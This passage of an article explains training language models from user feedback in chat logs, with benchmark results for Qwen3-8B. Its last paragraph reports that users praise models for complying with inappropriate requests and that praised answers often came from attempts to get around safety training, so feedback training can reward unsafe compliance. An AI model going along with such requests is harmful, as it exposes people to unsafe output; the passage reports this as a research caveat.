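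This calculation relies on a different skill from FLR, although it may look like FLR in reverse. The model must be able to interpret a complaint and act on it. Complaints mostly follow bad answers, so a model that only inferred which answer came before a complaint would assign the bad answer a higher probability, and training would reinforce that answer. The researchers avoid this by telling the model to use the message as guidance for its answer.

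They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that had been selected for signs of feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, math and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

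The gains are small, but the method needed no labels and no reward model. When it pools many users, it cannot distinguish feedback about taste from feedback about errors. However, a smaller Qwen model trained on a single simulated user's messages learned that user's preferred style within about 50 messages and reversed that style when the preference changed.

Users can also teach a model things its developer does not want. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and that users tended to praise models for going along with inappropriate requests. In the LMSYS chats, many of the praised answers came from attempts to get around a model's safety training, so a developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward those too. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method has the same problem, since it does not distinguish a helpful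 correction from a deliberate attempt to make the model less safe.
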